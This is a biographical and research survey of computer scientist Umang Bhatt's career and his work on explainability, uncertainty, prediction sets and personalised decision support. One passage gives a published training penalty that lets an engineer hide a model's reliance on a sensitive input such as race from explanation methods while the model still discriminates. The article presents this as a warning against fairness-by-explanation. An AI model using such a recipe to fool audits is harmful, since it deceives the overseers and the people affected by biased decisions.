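# Umang Bhatt: career and research, from Carnegie Mellon to a Cambridge post in trustworthy AI

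## Bhatt's career in outline: posts, funders and awards

Umang Bhatt is an American computer scientist who works on trustworthy artificial intelligence. He studies how to tell when people should rely on an AI system and what they need to know about it first. He studied electrical and computer engineering at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, earned a doctorate at the University of Cambridge under the machine learning researcher Adrian Weller, and spent two years on the faculty of New York University. In 2025 he returned to Cambridge as Assistant Professor in Trustworthy AI.

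| Dates | Post or degree |
|---|---|
| Aug 2015 – May 2019 | Bachelor's student, electrical and computer engineering, Carnegie Mellon |
| Jan 2017 – May 2018 | Co-founder, Percepsense, Pittsburgh |
| Jan 2017 – Sept 2019 | Research assistant, Carnegie Mellon |
| Aug 2017 – May 2019 | Master's student, electrical and computer engineering, Carnegie Mellon |
| May – Aug 2018 | Program management intern, Microsoft |
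| July 2018 – June 2020 | Student fellow, .406 Ventures (a Boston investment firm) |
| June 2019 – Sept 2020 | Research Fellow, Partnership on AI |
| Sept 2019 – Sept 2023 | PhD student, Cambridge, and Student Fellow, Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) |
| Oct 2020 – late 2021 | Fellow, Mozilla Foundation |
| Oct 2021 – 2022 | Enrichment student, Alan Turing Institute |
| From June 2022 | Fellow, Center for Research on Computation and Society, Harvard |
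| From Jan 2023 | Research Associate, later Senior Research Associate, Alan Turing Institute |
| Oct 2023 – 2025 | Assistant Professor and Faculty Fellow, New York University |
| 2024 – 2026 | Fellow, Center for Democracy & Technology |
| From 2025 | Assistant Professor in Trustworthy AI, Cambridge |
| By 2026 | Affiliated Assistant Professor, MBZUAI (an AI university in Abu Dhabi) |

Most of the months come from three of Bhatt's own CVs, from about late 2021, spring 2022 and about late 2023, all hosted on another person's website. Institutional pages confirm the main dates. Leverhulme CFI's profile *Umang Bhatt* lists him there from 2019 to 2023, and MBZUAI's *Umang Bhatt* gives the end date of the New York post. Alongside these jobs he advised Credo AI, a company that sells AI auditing software (2020–2021), the Responsible AI Institute, which certifies AI systems (from 2021), and, from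 2023, the consultancy Accenture and an OECD expert group on AI risk.

### Carnegie Mellon, 2015–2019

Bhatt started his master's in August 2017 while still an undergraduate. José Moura, a professor of electrical and computer engineering, advised him on the master's. He also did research with Pradeep Ravikumar of the machine learning department and Zico Kolter of the computer science department.

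The first project was about detecting potholes, not explaining models. In *Intelligent Pothole Detection and Road Condition Assessment*, Bhatt, Mani, Kolter and colleagues (2017) fixed an iPhone to the windscreen of a 2007 Toyota Prius and recorded its motion sensors five times a second. A passenger with a second phone pressed a button at each pothole. They collected 71 minutes of readings and recorded 96 potholes. Single readings were too noisy to use, so the team cut the drive into two-second windows, summarised each by its averages, spreads and extremes, and trained a classifier on the summaries.

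The classifier was right about 92.9% of windows, but potholes are rare, and a program that always answered "no pothole" would have scored 89.8%. Bhatt and colleagues reported this base rate along with more informative figures: 78% of the windows that the model flagged contained a pothole, but it found only 42% of the windows that had one. Results were better for telling good roads from bad, at 93.4% against a base rate of 82%. All the pothole data came from one car and one driver on one route.

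Bhatt co-founded Percepsense, a start-up that worked with the same kind of data, in January 2017 and left in May 2018. By his own account, the company built products to collect data from moving vehicles, and Honda acquired its data pipeline. His CVs are the only source for the sale, and they don't give a price.

By then his interests were shifting from what models can detect to how people interpret their output. That summer he worked at Microsoft on conversational software that could explain itself to readers of hardware manuals. He co-wrote a 2019 paper with Fei Fang, another of his Carnegie Mellon mentors, on how a robot's choice of words affects people playing a competitive game against it. He also wrote a short paper with Ravikumar and Moura on building trust between people and machines through interpretability, and one with Moura and Brian Davis on explaining diagnostic models.

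### The basic terms, at a patient's bedside

Medicine has remained one of Bhatt's standard examples. Suppose a model warns an intensive-care doctor that a patient will probably develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The warning alone gives the doctor little to work with. If the software also ranks the measurements that most influenced the prediction, say heart rate and then white-cell count, the doctor has an explanation. Methods that produce explanations are collectively called *explainability*. If the warning comes with a probability and a margin of error, such as "70%, give or take ten points", the doctor has an *uncertainty estimate*.

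*Algorithmic transparency* includes both of these and any other relevant information about how the model works, such as the fact that its makers trained it on data from patients at one hospital. The doctor, the patient, the hospital's managers and the regulator are all *stakeholders*, and they may need to know different things.

A model is *trustworthy* if it is right often enough, on patients like the one being treated, to deserve reliance. A doctor may *trust* it or not, for good reasons or bad. Following a poor model because its explanation looks sensible is *overreliance*, while ignoring a good model wastes useful help. An increase in trust is therefore not enough to show that transparency has succeeded, since trust in a bad model ought to fall. Bhatt told the University of Cambridge Department of Engineering in 2021 that transparency "is key to displaying the competence of machine learning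 models", and on this view it should display their incompetence equally well.

### Measuring explanations: the paper with Moura and Weller

At Carnegie Mellon and then at Cambridge, Bhatt worked on the problem that explanations can themselves be wrong. He was giving talks on combining explanations by December 2018, and the finished paper, *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020), listed him under both universities. Engineers had many methods for scoring a model's inputs by importance but no agreed way to choose among them, so the paper proposed three measures. In slides for a talk on the paper, Bhatt paired each measure with a plain question.

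*Sensitivity*: "Do similar inputs have similar explanations?" Let $f$ be the model, $x$ the patient's data and $g(f,x)$ the list of importance scores. Take every patient $z$ who lies within a distance $r$ of $x$ and for whom the model gives the same output; call this group $\mathcal{N}_r$. The maximum sensitivity is the largest gap $D$ between their explanations and the patient's own:

$$\mu_M = \max_{z \in \mathcal{N}_r} D\big(g(f,x),\, g(f,z)\big)$$

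An average version replaces the largest gap with the mean one. Low is good.

*Faithfulness*: "Does the explanation capture features important to the prediction?" Pick a random subset $S$ of the inputs, overwrite them with a neutral baseline value, and see how far the model's output moves. If the scores are faithful, the output should move most when the overwritten inputs had high scores. Repeating this over many subsets of the same size gives a correlation:

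$$\mu_F = \operatorname{corr}_S\Big(\sum_{i \in S} g(f,x)_i,\; f(x) - f(x_{[x_S = \bar{x}_S]})\Big)$$

Here $x_{[x_S = \bar{x}_S]}$ is the patient's data with the chosen inputs set to the baseline. High is good.

*Complexity* ("Is the explanation digestible?") is the entropy of the scores' absolute values, each taken as a share of their total. Entropy is a standard measure of how evenly something is spread, so complexity is zero when an explanation rests on one input and reaches its maximum, $\ln d$, when the weight is spread equally over all $d$ inputs.

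The team tried six explanation methods on models for census incomes, iris flowers, handwritten digits and intensive-care records. The intensive-care model predicted sepsis from seventeen measurements with 91% accuracy. No method was the most faithful on every problem. SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for dividing credit among players, called the Shapley value, was the most faithful on the two smallest problems. On the hospital data, with ten inputs overwritten at a time, DeepLift was the most faithful when the baseline was zero, with a correlation of 0.84. When the baseline was the average patient, DeepLift's correlation fell to 0.54 and a different method was the most faithful. The ranking therefore depended on a setting that the engineer has to choose, which is a drawback in a measure meant to settle such choices.

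When no single explanation method is best, a blend of several may be better, but Bhatt and colleagues showed that averaging explanations can make them more complex. Suppose one method gives two inputs the scores $(-1, 0)$ and another gives them $(0, 1)$. Each explanation has complexity zero because it puts all its weight on one input, but their average, $(-0.5, 0.5)$, has the highest complexity possible. The paper therefore gives two procedures for finding less complex blends. One moves in small steps between the candidate explanations and their average, and keeps a step only if complexity falls. The other takes the candidates in pairs, finds the least complex blend of each pair, and repeats this on the results. The pairwise search reduced complexity from 3.688, the best score of any single method, to 3.208, but this was on only one image of a handwritten digit, which is weak evidence.

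To reduce sensitivity, they borrowed an idea from doctors, who judge a new patient partly by vital signs and partly by memories of earlier patients. Their method, Aggregate Valuation of Antecedents (AVA), finds the patients in the data who most resemble the new one, computes a Shapley explanation for each, and averages these with more weight on the closer matches. Shapley values add up linearly, so the result is still a set of Shapley values. Average sensitivity fell on all three datasets they tried, including a drop from 0.47 to 0.31 on the sepsis data. Other gains were slight, such as a fall in maximum sensitivity on the iris data from 1.20 to 1.18, with a spread of about 0.3 around each figure. On the sepsis data, the complexity of the explanations also rose from 2.33 to 2.61.

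Low sensitivity alone is easy to achieve, since a method that gave every patient the same ranking would score a perfect zero. AVA is somewhat like this because it explains one patient by reference to others, and the paper has no faithfulness score for it. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledged that they had improved one criterion at a time, and they left the trade-offs between criteria to later work.

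Other researchers took up both parts of the paper. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) cites its measures of average sensitivity, faithfulness and complexity among the field's metrics, and develops the idea of blending explanations further. How to measure faithfulness remains unsettled. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes that rival measures rank the same explanations differently, and traces the disagreement to what each measure compares, how it assesses the model's response, and how it adds up the results.

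### Who paid for the doctorate

Bhatt's CVs put scholarships, jobs and prizes under one heading, "Select Fellowships and Awards". They are easier to understand apart.

The main support for Bhatt's PhD was a scholarship from CFI, a Cambridge research centre on the nature and effects of AI. It ran from 2019 to 2023 under the centre's Trust and Transparency project. The Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, funded it along with a second donor, whose name differs between sources. Bhatt's CVs list DeepMind, the Cambridge Machine Learning Group's page *Umang Bhatt* lists Google, and Bhatt's website now lists "Google DeepMind". Google has owned DeepMind since 2014 and gave the combined lab its present name in 2023, so these are very probably three names for the same donor. Either way, a leading AI developer helped pay for a doctorate on whether AI deserves trust, and Bhatt disclosed the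 funding in the 2020 paper.

The enrichment studentship at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, gave him a place there for up to twelve months while he continued the PhD. He planned to work with the institute's Safe and Ethical AI programme and meet regulators during that time. Bhatt dates the start to October 2021. The Org's directory entry, *Umang Bhatt*, gives September, but it also lists the whole period under the senior title he acquired later, so October is the safer date.

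As a student, Bhatt was also one of three co-investigators on a 2021–2022 project about "social explainability", led by Frens Kroeger of Coventry University. The British funding council EPSRC gave the project £107,000.

### Competitive prizes

Bhatt's most prominent award is the J.P. Morgan AI PhD Fellowship (2022–2023). The University of Cambridge Department of Engineering, in *PhD student Umang Bhatt has been awarded a J.P. Morgan AI PhD Fellowship*, called it a competitive award for outstanding students. Thirteen people received it that year, two of them in the United Kingdom, and Bhatt was the first recipient at Cambridge. It recognised his work on transparency and on how people make decisions with a model's help. It also provided funding; Idle, in *Imperial Computing PhD student receives 2021 J.P. Morgan PhD Fellowship*, described the previous year's award as covering tuition and a stipend.

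Bhatt won his earlier prizes at Carnegie Mellon. In 2017 he received a university award for presenting undergraduate research and a US National Science Foundation I-Corps award, which supports turning research into products. In 2019 his talk on explaining diagnostic models won the best presentation award at a symposium on interpretable AI run by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He also held the H. F. McCullough scholarship in 2016 and the Lovett Family scholarship in 2019.

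### Fellowships that were posts

At the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies, universities and civil society groups together, Bhatt led the work on transparency, including an interview study of how companies use explanations. The Mozilla Foundation, the charity behind the Firefox browser, then chose him as one of 29 fellows from 14 countries. Only two of the fellows were PhD students. He used the fellowship to study what people affected by AI systems need to know about them, and to develop explanations that use examples. His CVs give different end dates for the fellowship, September 2021 and December 2021.

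Sources differ on the length of Bhatt's Harvard fellowship. The Harvard Center for Research on Computation and Society's page *Umang Bhatt* lists him as a "2022 CRCS Summer Fellow", as does his CV from that spring, with the computer scientists Milind Tambe and Himabindu Lakkaraju as hosts. His CV from late 2023 lists him as a "Research Fellow" from June 2022 to March 2023. Harvard may have extended the stay, but its page confirms only the summer.

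MBZUAI lists Bhatt's most recent fellowship, from 2024 to 2026, at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington nonprofit that works on civil rights in technology policy. MBZUAI is the only source for this fellowship, and it doesn't describe the duties or pay.

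## The Cambridge doctorate with Adrian Weller and the Partnership on AI study

Adrian Weller, Bhatt's PhD supervisor, is a Director of Research in Machine Learning at Cambridge and previously held senior jobs in finance. The University of Cambridge's *Adrian Weller* page lists explainability, fairness, robustness, privacy, safety and ethics among his interests. According to a second Cambridge profile, he also directs CFI's programme on trust and society and heads the work on safe and ethical AI at the Alan Turing Institute. Bhatt's doctorate was similarly broad, combining interviews with companies, new algorithms, and experiments on the people who would use them.

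Bhatt's CV lists his PhD examiners as Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer. For the first year of his doctorate, Bhatt was also a research fellow at the Partnership on AI, so he could ask its members how they used explanations in practice.

### What organisations did with explanations in 2019

By 2019 researchers had published many ways of explaining a model, and European data protection law entitled people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions. Hardly anyone had checked whether organisations used these methods, or who saw the explanations. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang et al., 2019) reported interviews with roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations. Its ten authors included Weller, Moura, and Alice Xiang and Peter Eckersley of the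 Partnership. Others worked for IBM, Baidu and two smaller AI companies.

About twenty of the interviewees were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanations. Fiddler Labs, which sells explainability software, led these interviews and asked what made models hard to deploy. Most struggled with debugging. They wanted to know why a model did badly on certain inputs, or which of its sixty features it could do without. Some wanted a warning when incoming data drifted away from the training data. Others needed reasons to give to customers who complained, or evidence for the internal audits that financial firms must carry out on their models.

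The other thirty or so people, from about twenty organisations, mostly talked about explanations already in use. Around half were engineers or research scientists, a third were executives, and the rest were professors who had consulted for companies. The paper lists eight deployments. In five of them the explanations went to engineers, and in the other three they went to loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators. The list includes no case in which a borrower, a policyholder or a user whose post was deleted saw an explanation.

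Two cases help explain this pattern. One company built software that recognises drivers' facial expressions on video. Its engineers used heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that mattered most, and found that a detector for raised cheeks relied on the mouth. People raise their cheeks when they smile, so the detector had picked up the wrong cue. Engineers can act on that finding in a way that drivers can't. The other company, an insurer, wanted to show its customers which past drivers had most influenced their premiums. But the calculation was too slow, and when it did finish, many of the most influential drivers were outliers who influenced everyone's premium.

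Interviewees gave other reasons for keeping explanations in-house. Explanations often disagreed with domain experts, whose judgement organisations treated as the standard of truth, and could leak private training data. At some organisations, explainability had become a formality because senior managers had promoted it. Bhatt and colleagues advised organisations to decide who an explanation is for, ask those people what they need, and find out how they will use the explanation.

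The paper gives no count to support its statement that most explanations went to engineers, and fifty interviews can't establish the share. Many of the people who described deployments were engineers or scientists, so they knew most about engineering uses. One healthcare case used a faster version of a method that two of the co-authors had helped invent. A vendor led the interviews about unmet needs and asked, among other things, whether explainability would help. The study included no interviews with people as borrowers, patients or drivers.

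Most of the organisations with deployments belonged to the Partnership on AI, a body for good practice, so they were unusual. This probably strengthens the finding that organisations rarely showed explanations to outsiders, since those less interested in good practice are unlikely to have done more. The finding is about 2019, when a typical case was a model that scored loans or flagged images, and it doesn't show who receives explanations now.

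The Partnership then brought in people from other professions for a day-long workshop. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020) lists 33 participants from five countries: 15 in machine learning development, nine policymakers, six legal experts and three designers. They discussed software that screens rental applications and explains its refusals. Brokers and experienced applicants would probably learn from the explanations how to succeed next time, while people already at a disadvantage would keep being rejected. A participant from a healthcare organisation pointed out that doctors understand some diseases much better than others, so they need to know how confident a model is in each diagnosis.

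Explanations that do reach outsiders can also deceive them. In 2020 Botty Dimanov, Bhatt, Mateja Jamnik and Weller showed how to doctor a finished model so that popular explanation methods no longer reveal its use of a sensitive input, such as race. Bhatt gives the recipe in the slides for his thesis talk, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*. The engineer retrains the model to minimise

$$L' = L + \frac{\alpha}{n}\,\big\lVert \nabla_{X_{:,j}} L \big\rVert_p$$

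Here $L$ is the model's usual training error on $n$ examples, and the added term measures how steeply that error changes with the sensitive input $j$. The constant $\alpha$ sets how strongly training penalizes that slope. The doctored model behaves almost as before and can still discriminate, but the sensitive input's importance score falls sharply. Bhatt concludes on his slide: "Don't assure model fairness via explanations".

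### CLUE: explaining why a model is unsure

Explaining a model's prediction is less useful when the prediction is little better than a guess. In *Getting a CLUE*, Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) proposed explaining the model's uncertainty instead. Their method, Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations, looks for the smallest realistic change to an input that would make the model more certain. The parts of the input that change are good candidates for the source of the uncertainty.

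CLUE requires a model whose uncertainty can be measured, and the team used a Bayesian neural network. This kind of network averages the predictions from many plausible sets of internal weights, rather than using the single set that ordinary training produces, and its uncertainty rises where those predictions differ. For a yes-or-no prediction, the uncertainty $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which ranges from zero when one answer has probability 1 to 0.69 when both are equally likely.

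The search also has to stay realistic. It is often easy to make a network certain by feeding it nonsense, such as a handwritten digit covered in odd specks, or a loan applicant aged minus ten. The team therefore trained a second network, a variational autoencoder, which compresses each example into a short code $z$ and rebuilds the example from the code. It learned from real data, so what it rebuilds tends to look like real data. CLUE searches through these codes for the one that minimises

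$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \mathcal{H}\big(y \mid \mu_\theta(x \mid z)\big) + d\big(\mu_\theta(x \mid z),\, x_0\big)$$

where $x_0$ is the original input and $\mu_\theta(x \mid z)$ is the example rebuilt from code $z$. The distance $d$ is, in the main experiments, the sum of the absolute changes to the inputs multiplied by a constant, which favours explanations that change only a few things.

To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose the sepsis model gives a patient a 50% chance of sepsis, so $\mathcal{H}$ is 0.69. Moving the white-cell count to a typical value lowers $\mathcal{H}$ to 0.30 and adds a distance of 0.10, for a total of 0.40. Changing the white-cell count, heart rate and temperature together lowers $\mathcal{H}$ to 0.05 but adds a distance of 0.60, for a total of 0.65. CLUE would select the change to the white-cell count alone because its total is lower, and the doctor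 would know to look at that measurement again.

The program starts from the code of the original input, rebuilds the example, computes the total and adjusts the code slightly to reduce the total. It does this between three and 35 times, stopping early if progress stalls. For tables of data, it then highlights every changed category and every number that has moved by at least 15 percentile points.

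Antorán and colleagues tested whether people could learn anything from the results. In each survey question, participants saw one case the model was uncertain about and one it was certain about, then predicted whether it would be certain about a new case. The cases came from data on law students' performance and from COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending. In one question, the model was uncertain about a white man under 25 with a misdemeanour charge, one prior conviction and a history of reoffending. It was certain about a Black man of the same age with the same type of charge but no history of reoffending. Participants had to predict whether the model would be certain about a young Hispanic man who also had no history of reoffending.

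Forty graduate students in machine learning took part, ten for each way of choosing the certain case.

| How the team got the certain case | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Generated by CLUE | 82.2% |
| Picked by a person from real cases | 62.2% |
| Picked at random | 61.7% |
| One step in the direction that reduces uncertainty fastest | 52.8% |

With CLUE, the students answered 148 of 180 questions correctly. The one-step method, a simpler kind of explanation, did worse than random examples and about as well as a coin toss. The significance tests assume that the answers are independent of one another, and Antorán and colleagues concede that they may not be, but CLUE's lead of twenty points is hard to dismiss. The task is narrow, however. The result shows that students who know machine learning could predict when a model would be unsure, but it does not show that a doctor or loan officer would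 make better decisions.

The quality of CLUE's explanations also depends on its autoencoder. When the team used one that was too small to rebuild its inputs accurately, the explanations included changes unrelated to the model's uncertainty. One uncertain input can also have many CLUEs. Ley, Bhatt and Weller (2021), in *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates*, found that many of these are redundant. They proposed a way to generate a varied set, and another that learns a single transformation for a whole group of uncertain inputs. Bhatt mentored Dan Ley, a master's student whose thesis won a prize in the engineering department.

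### Prediction sets: more trust, the same accuracy

A model can also indicate uncertainty by giving several possible answers. *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams* (Babbar, Bhatt and Weller, 2022) tested whether this helps people. Varun Babbar, another master's student Bhatt mentored, won the same thesis prize a year after Ley.

The answers came from conformal prediction, a technique that turns a model's scores into a list of labels with a known error rate. An engineer sets aside some examples with known answers and notes the score $s$ that the model gives to the right label each time. The engineer then finds the threshold $\tau$ that 90% of those scores reach. For a new picture $x$, the prediction set contains every label that reaches the threshold:

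$$\Gamma(x) = \{\,y : s(x,y) \ge \tau\,\}$$

If new pictures resemble the old ones, the set will contain the right label about 90% of the time, averaged over all pictures, but this rate isn't guaranteed for each picture. The set may contain one label for an easy picture and a dozen for a hard one.

The team recruited thirty people online and had them sort 18 photographs from CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small images in 100 categories. Half of the participants saw the model's best guess, such as "orange" for a picture of a pear. The other half saw a prediction set, such as "orange, pear", and were told the model was 90% sure that the set contained the correct answer.

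| | Single label | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76% | 76% |
| Trust in the model (1–10) | 5.87 | 8.00 |
| Usefulness of the predictions (1–10) | 5.43 | 6.94 |
| Confidence in own answers (1–10) | 7.21 | 7.88 |

Trust rose by more than two points while accuracy stayed the same, although both groups were rating the same underlying model. The choice of pictures favoured the sets, which always contained the correct label, while the single label was wrong on six pictures. People shown sets were still no more accurate. With fifteen people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small gain, but these accuracy figures don't support the abstract's claim that prediction sets improve team performance over a single label.

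The sets in this experiment were short, but across the whole collection, one version of the technique produced more than 15 labels for a fifth of the pictures. A list that long barely narrows the choice and gives people more wrong answers to pick from. For one picture of a forest, the set was "willow tree, snake, ray, crocodile, lizard".

Babbar and colleagues' remedy was to have the model defer on some pictures, making no suggestion and leaving the decision to the person. They trained it to defer where a person was likely to do better, then recalculated the threshold using only the remaining pictures. The model tends to give correct labels higher scores on those pictures, so the threshold rises and fewer wrong labels reach it. When the model deferred on a fifth of the pictures, the average set shrank from 3.75 labels to 2.36.

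For the next experiment, they recruited 60 people to sort 15 pictures. Half saw ordinary sets for every picture. The other half saw shorter sets for 12 pictures and, for the remaining three, a message that the classifier was too unsure to make a suggestion. With deferral, accuracy was 76% and trust was 8.00, compared with 67% and 6.87 without it.

The ordinary sets for those three pictures contained only wrong labels, and people gave one of those labels as their answer 93% of the time, a clear case of overreliance. Deferral only partly solved the problem, since the reported averages imply that people who got no suggestion were right little more than a quarter of the time on these pictures. The team had also picked pictures that suited the method, so that every deferral replaced a set with no right answer in it and every shortened set still contained the right one. In ordinary use some deferrals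 would withhold good advice, so the nine-point gain is probably higher than ordinary use would produce. Bhatt's slides illustrate prediction sets with a radiologist, but the people in the experiments were online recruits naming everyday things.

### The thesis: from explaining models to helping people decide

Bhatt's thesis, *Trustworthy Machine Learning: From Algorithmic Transparency to Decision Support* (2023), begins with the interviews, which found that explanations seldom benefited anyone outside the organisation. Bhatt then develops two methods of explanation for particular uses, CLUE and DIVINE, and tests them on people. DIVINE, which he built with Isabel Chien, Bilal Zafar and Weller, explains a model by showing some of the training examples that influenced it.

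DIVINE bears on the insurer's problem with oddities. If a program picks training examples by influence alone, it may return several that are much alike. DIVINE looks for a set $S$ of $m$ examples that are both influential and different from one another:

$$\max_{S \subseteq \mathcal{D},\ |S| = m} I(S) + \gamma R(S)$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the training data, $I(S)$ adds up the influence of the chosen examples, $R(S)$ is higher when they are more varied, and $\gamma$ sets how much variety counts. Bhatt and his co-authors showed people sets of examples and asked them to draw the line where the model switches from one answer to the other. People drew it more accurately with DIVINE's examples.

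Up to this point in the thesis, Bhatt measures success by whether people understand the model. He then examines when their decisions improve, whatever kind of help they get. Explanations become only one of several forms of decision support, alongside a bare prediction or the consensus of other experts, and for some decisions no support may be best.

The best argument for the change comes from the prediction-set study, which the thesis abstract doesn't mention. The abstract opens with the claim that explanations and uncertainty estimates demonstrate a model's trustworthiness to the decision-maker. Babbar and colleagues had found that an uncertainty estimate can raise trust without improving decisions, and that withholding it can sometimes do more good. If so, designers of decision support have to examine people's decisions as well as their trust ratings.

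Late in his doctorate, Bhatt turned to the problem of choosing between forms of support. *Algorithmic Transparency in Machine Learning*, a 2022 version of his thesis talk, covered the interviews, CLUE and prediction sets but not this problem. By September 2023 the thesis had a chapter on it, in which a program learns from each person's answers what kind of help to offer them. Bhatt continued that work at New York University.

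## New York University and the Alan Turing Institute: choosing when AI should help

Bhatt became an Assistant Professor and Faculty Fellow at New York University's Center for Data Science in October 2023, a month after finishing his PhD, and stayed until 2025. The post is fixed-term and outside the tenure track. It suits recent PhD graduates who want to run their own research before looking for a permanent job.

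Bhatt also kept his post at the Alan Turing Institute, where his project was the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI (ELSA), an EU-funded network of research groups. He lists a postdoctoral researcher, Mackenzie Jorgensen, and a research assistant, Kendall Brogle, as former members of his group there.

The prediction-set experiments left Bhatt with the practical problem of working out when to hide a model's suggestion, and from whom, if hiding it sometimes improves a decision.

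### A policy for each person

Babbar and colleagues' program had withheld its suggestions on the same pictures for every user, but a suggestion that helps a novice may distract an expert. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposed learning separately for each person which kind of help to give. Bhatt led the work jointly with Valerie Chen of Carnegie Mellon. Their co-authors included Weller; Ameet Talwalkar, a colleague of Chen's; and Katherine Collins, a Cambridge PhD student whose master's thesis Bhatt had co-supervised. The paper appeared at AAAI, a major AI conference, in 2025.

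A *decision support policy* is a rule that looks at a case $x$ and picks one form of help from a fixed list $A_1, \dots, A_k$. The list might contain no help at all, a model's prediction, and the consensus of other experts. Whatever the policy picks, the person makes the final decision. Write $r_{A_i}(x;h)$ for the chance that person $h$ gets case $x$ wrong when given help $A_i$. The best policy for that person is then

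$$\pi^*(x) = \arg\min_{A_i} \; r_{A_i}(x;h)$$

or in words, offer whichever help leaves this person least likely to be wrong on this case.

One of the team's simulated people, for example, faces three types of case, assumed here to be equally common. Two forms of help are available, which could be working alone and seeing a model's prediction.

| | Errors on type 1 | Errors on type 2 | Errors on type 3 | Average |
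|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always alone | 70% | 10% | 70% | 50% |
| Always with the prediction | 10% | 70% | 10% | 30% |
| Prediction hidden for type 2 only | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Someone who knew only the averages would leave the model on all the time and accept three times as many errors as necessary.

Nobody knows these rates for a new person. Earlier methods mostly estimated them from past decisions, which a newcomer doesn't have. Bhatt and Chen's tool, Modiste, learns them as the person works. It treats the problem as a *contextual bandit*, the standard name for repeatedly choosing among options whose results depend on the situation and can be learned only by trying them.

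The more successful of its two versions chooses help based on similar past cases. For the first 25 cases, it picks a form of help at random and records whether the person was right. For each later case, it finds the eight most similar earlier cases, works out how often the person erred with each form of help, and offers the form with the lowest error rate. It still chooses at random one time in ten, in case the early results were due to chance.

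Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person is given a maths question. They answered five of the eight most similar earlier questions alone and got one wrong (20%). They saw a chatbot's answer on the other three and got two wrong (67%). So Modiste hides the chatbot's answer this time and adds the result to its record. When the cases were pictures, this method lowered the error rate of the simulated person in the table to between 14% and 20%, depending on how much it experimented. The ideal was 10%.

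### Eighty people, two tasks

The team recruited 80 people online and gave each person one of two tasks. Thirty sorted 100 small pictures of birds, cats, deer, frogs and horses. Fifty answered 60 multiple-choice questions on elementary mathematics, biology, computer science and US foreign policy. After every answer, participants learned whether they had been right and whether the help had been right.

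The researchers designed the picture task so that no single form of help would be enough. They blurred every animal except the birds. A simulated model always named deer and cats correctly and always got the other animals wrong, while votes from about 50 earlier annotators were useful only for horses and frogs. Modiste learned this pattern from each person's errors. People using the look-up version made significantly fewer errors than people in any other group, including those who followed a single policy learned from earlier participants.

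That shows the learning works when there is a strong pattern to learn. The question task better indicates whether such patterns exist in ordinary life, and its results were weaker. The help came from text-davinci-003, a 2022 OpenAI language model that answered 89% of the biology questions correctly, 91% of the computer science and 87% of the foreign policy, but only 29% of the mathematics, where the team had deliberately lowered its accuracy. People with Modiste did better than people with no help but, on average, no better than people who saw the model's answer every time.

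Most participants were better off with the model, so there was little to personalise. Modiste still learned to hide the model's answer on mathematics from many of the people who were good at it, and results varied less from person to person. In his slides, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Bhatt fairly sums up the outcome as "Similar Performance, Cheaper Cost!!!", which is a much smaller claim than saying that Modiste improves decisions.

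The groups were also small, with five people in each picture group and ten in each question group. Bhatt and colleagues compared errors over the last ten trials only, so each group's score rests on 50 or 100 answers and leaves out the mistakes people made while Modiste was still experimenting. Those mistakes did no harm with pictures of frogs, but a hospital would have to count them because the randomly chosen help would affect decisions about 25 patients.

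Modiste learns from immediate feedback on each decision, which a hospital would also struggle to provide. Bhatt and colleagues list this among the limitations, along with the need for someone to list the possible forms of help in advance.

People still had to decide how to use the help a policy showed them. The team scored each participant on how often they agreed with the help when it was right and departed from it when it was wrong. On the question task, people with low scores tended to end up with more errors (correlations of −0.47 and −0.59 for the two versions). One participant admitted that "sometime I trusted it too much, instead of thinking the answer through".

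The team also worried that employers could use a tool like this to track staff or to keep the best systems for a favoured few. They expected that an organisation would have to justify itself to anyone it shut out, and suggested gentler measures, such as hiding the model's answer behind a click. Collins, Bhatt and others followed this up in a 2024 paper on such "frictions". Bhatt's slides also list user studies of selective access with football referees, city inspectors and cardiologists.

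### When should algorithms resign?

Modiste hides the model on numerical grounds. Organisations have other reasons for switching AI off, which Bhatt examined with Holli Sargeant, a legal scholar at Cambridge. *When Should Algorithms Resign?* (Bhatt and Sargeant, 2024) defines *algorithmic resignation* as an organisation deliberately limiting algorithmic assistance in favour of unaided human decisions. The name is slightly misleading because managers, not the algorithm, decide beforehand when to limit its use, and engineers build the rule into the software.

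That last part separates the proposal from an ordinary staff policy. Bhatt and Sargeant cite a 2023 verdict in California, where a jury cleared Tesla's Autopilot of blame for a fatal crash because, by their account, Tesla had told drivers to stay in full control. Such a warning may settle who is liable, but it does little to keep a driver alert. They would rather the system itself restrict its use in situations where people tend to misuse it.

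An organisation can do this more or less strictly. It can bar access, or have a chatbot decline questions that verge on legal advice and offer general legal information instead. It can also leave the system on and attach a warning. For example, a content moderation tool can display a warning that its result is very uncertain and suggest a manual review.

The trigger may be the system's performance, for example when a case is unlike its training data or the system's uncertainty passes a threshold. It may be the user's expertise, so a junior doctor might get more help than a senior one. Or it may be a rule unrelated to either. A law firm might let staff use ChatGPT for internal research but not for dealing with clients, and let paralegals use it for routine tasks but bar attorneys from using it for legal advice.

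Bhatt and Sargeant give financial, reputational and legal reasons for using AI selectively. Doing so avoids costly errors from overreliance, signals good faith to the public, and helps with regulation, including the EU's AI Act, European limits on decisions made solely by machine, and a US executive order on AI that President Trump revoked in January 2025. These benefits all go to the organisation, and the patients or clients affected by the decisions gain only indirectly, if the decisions get better.

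### The case against withholding a better system

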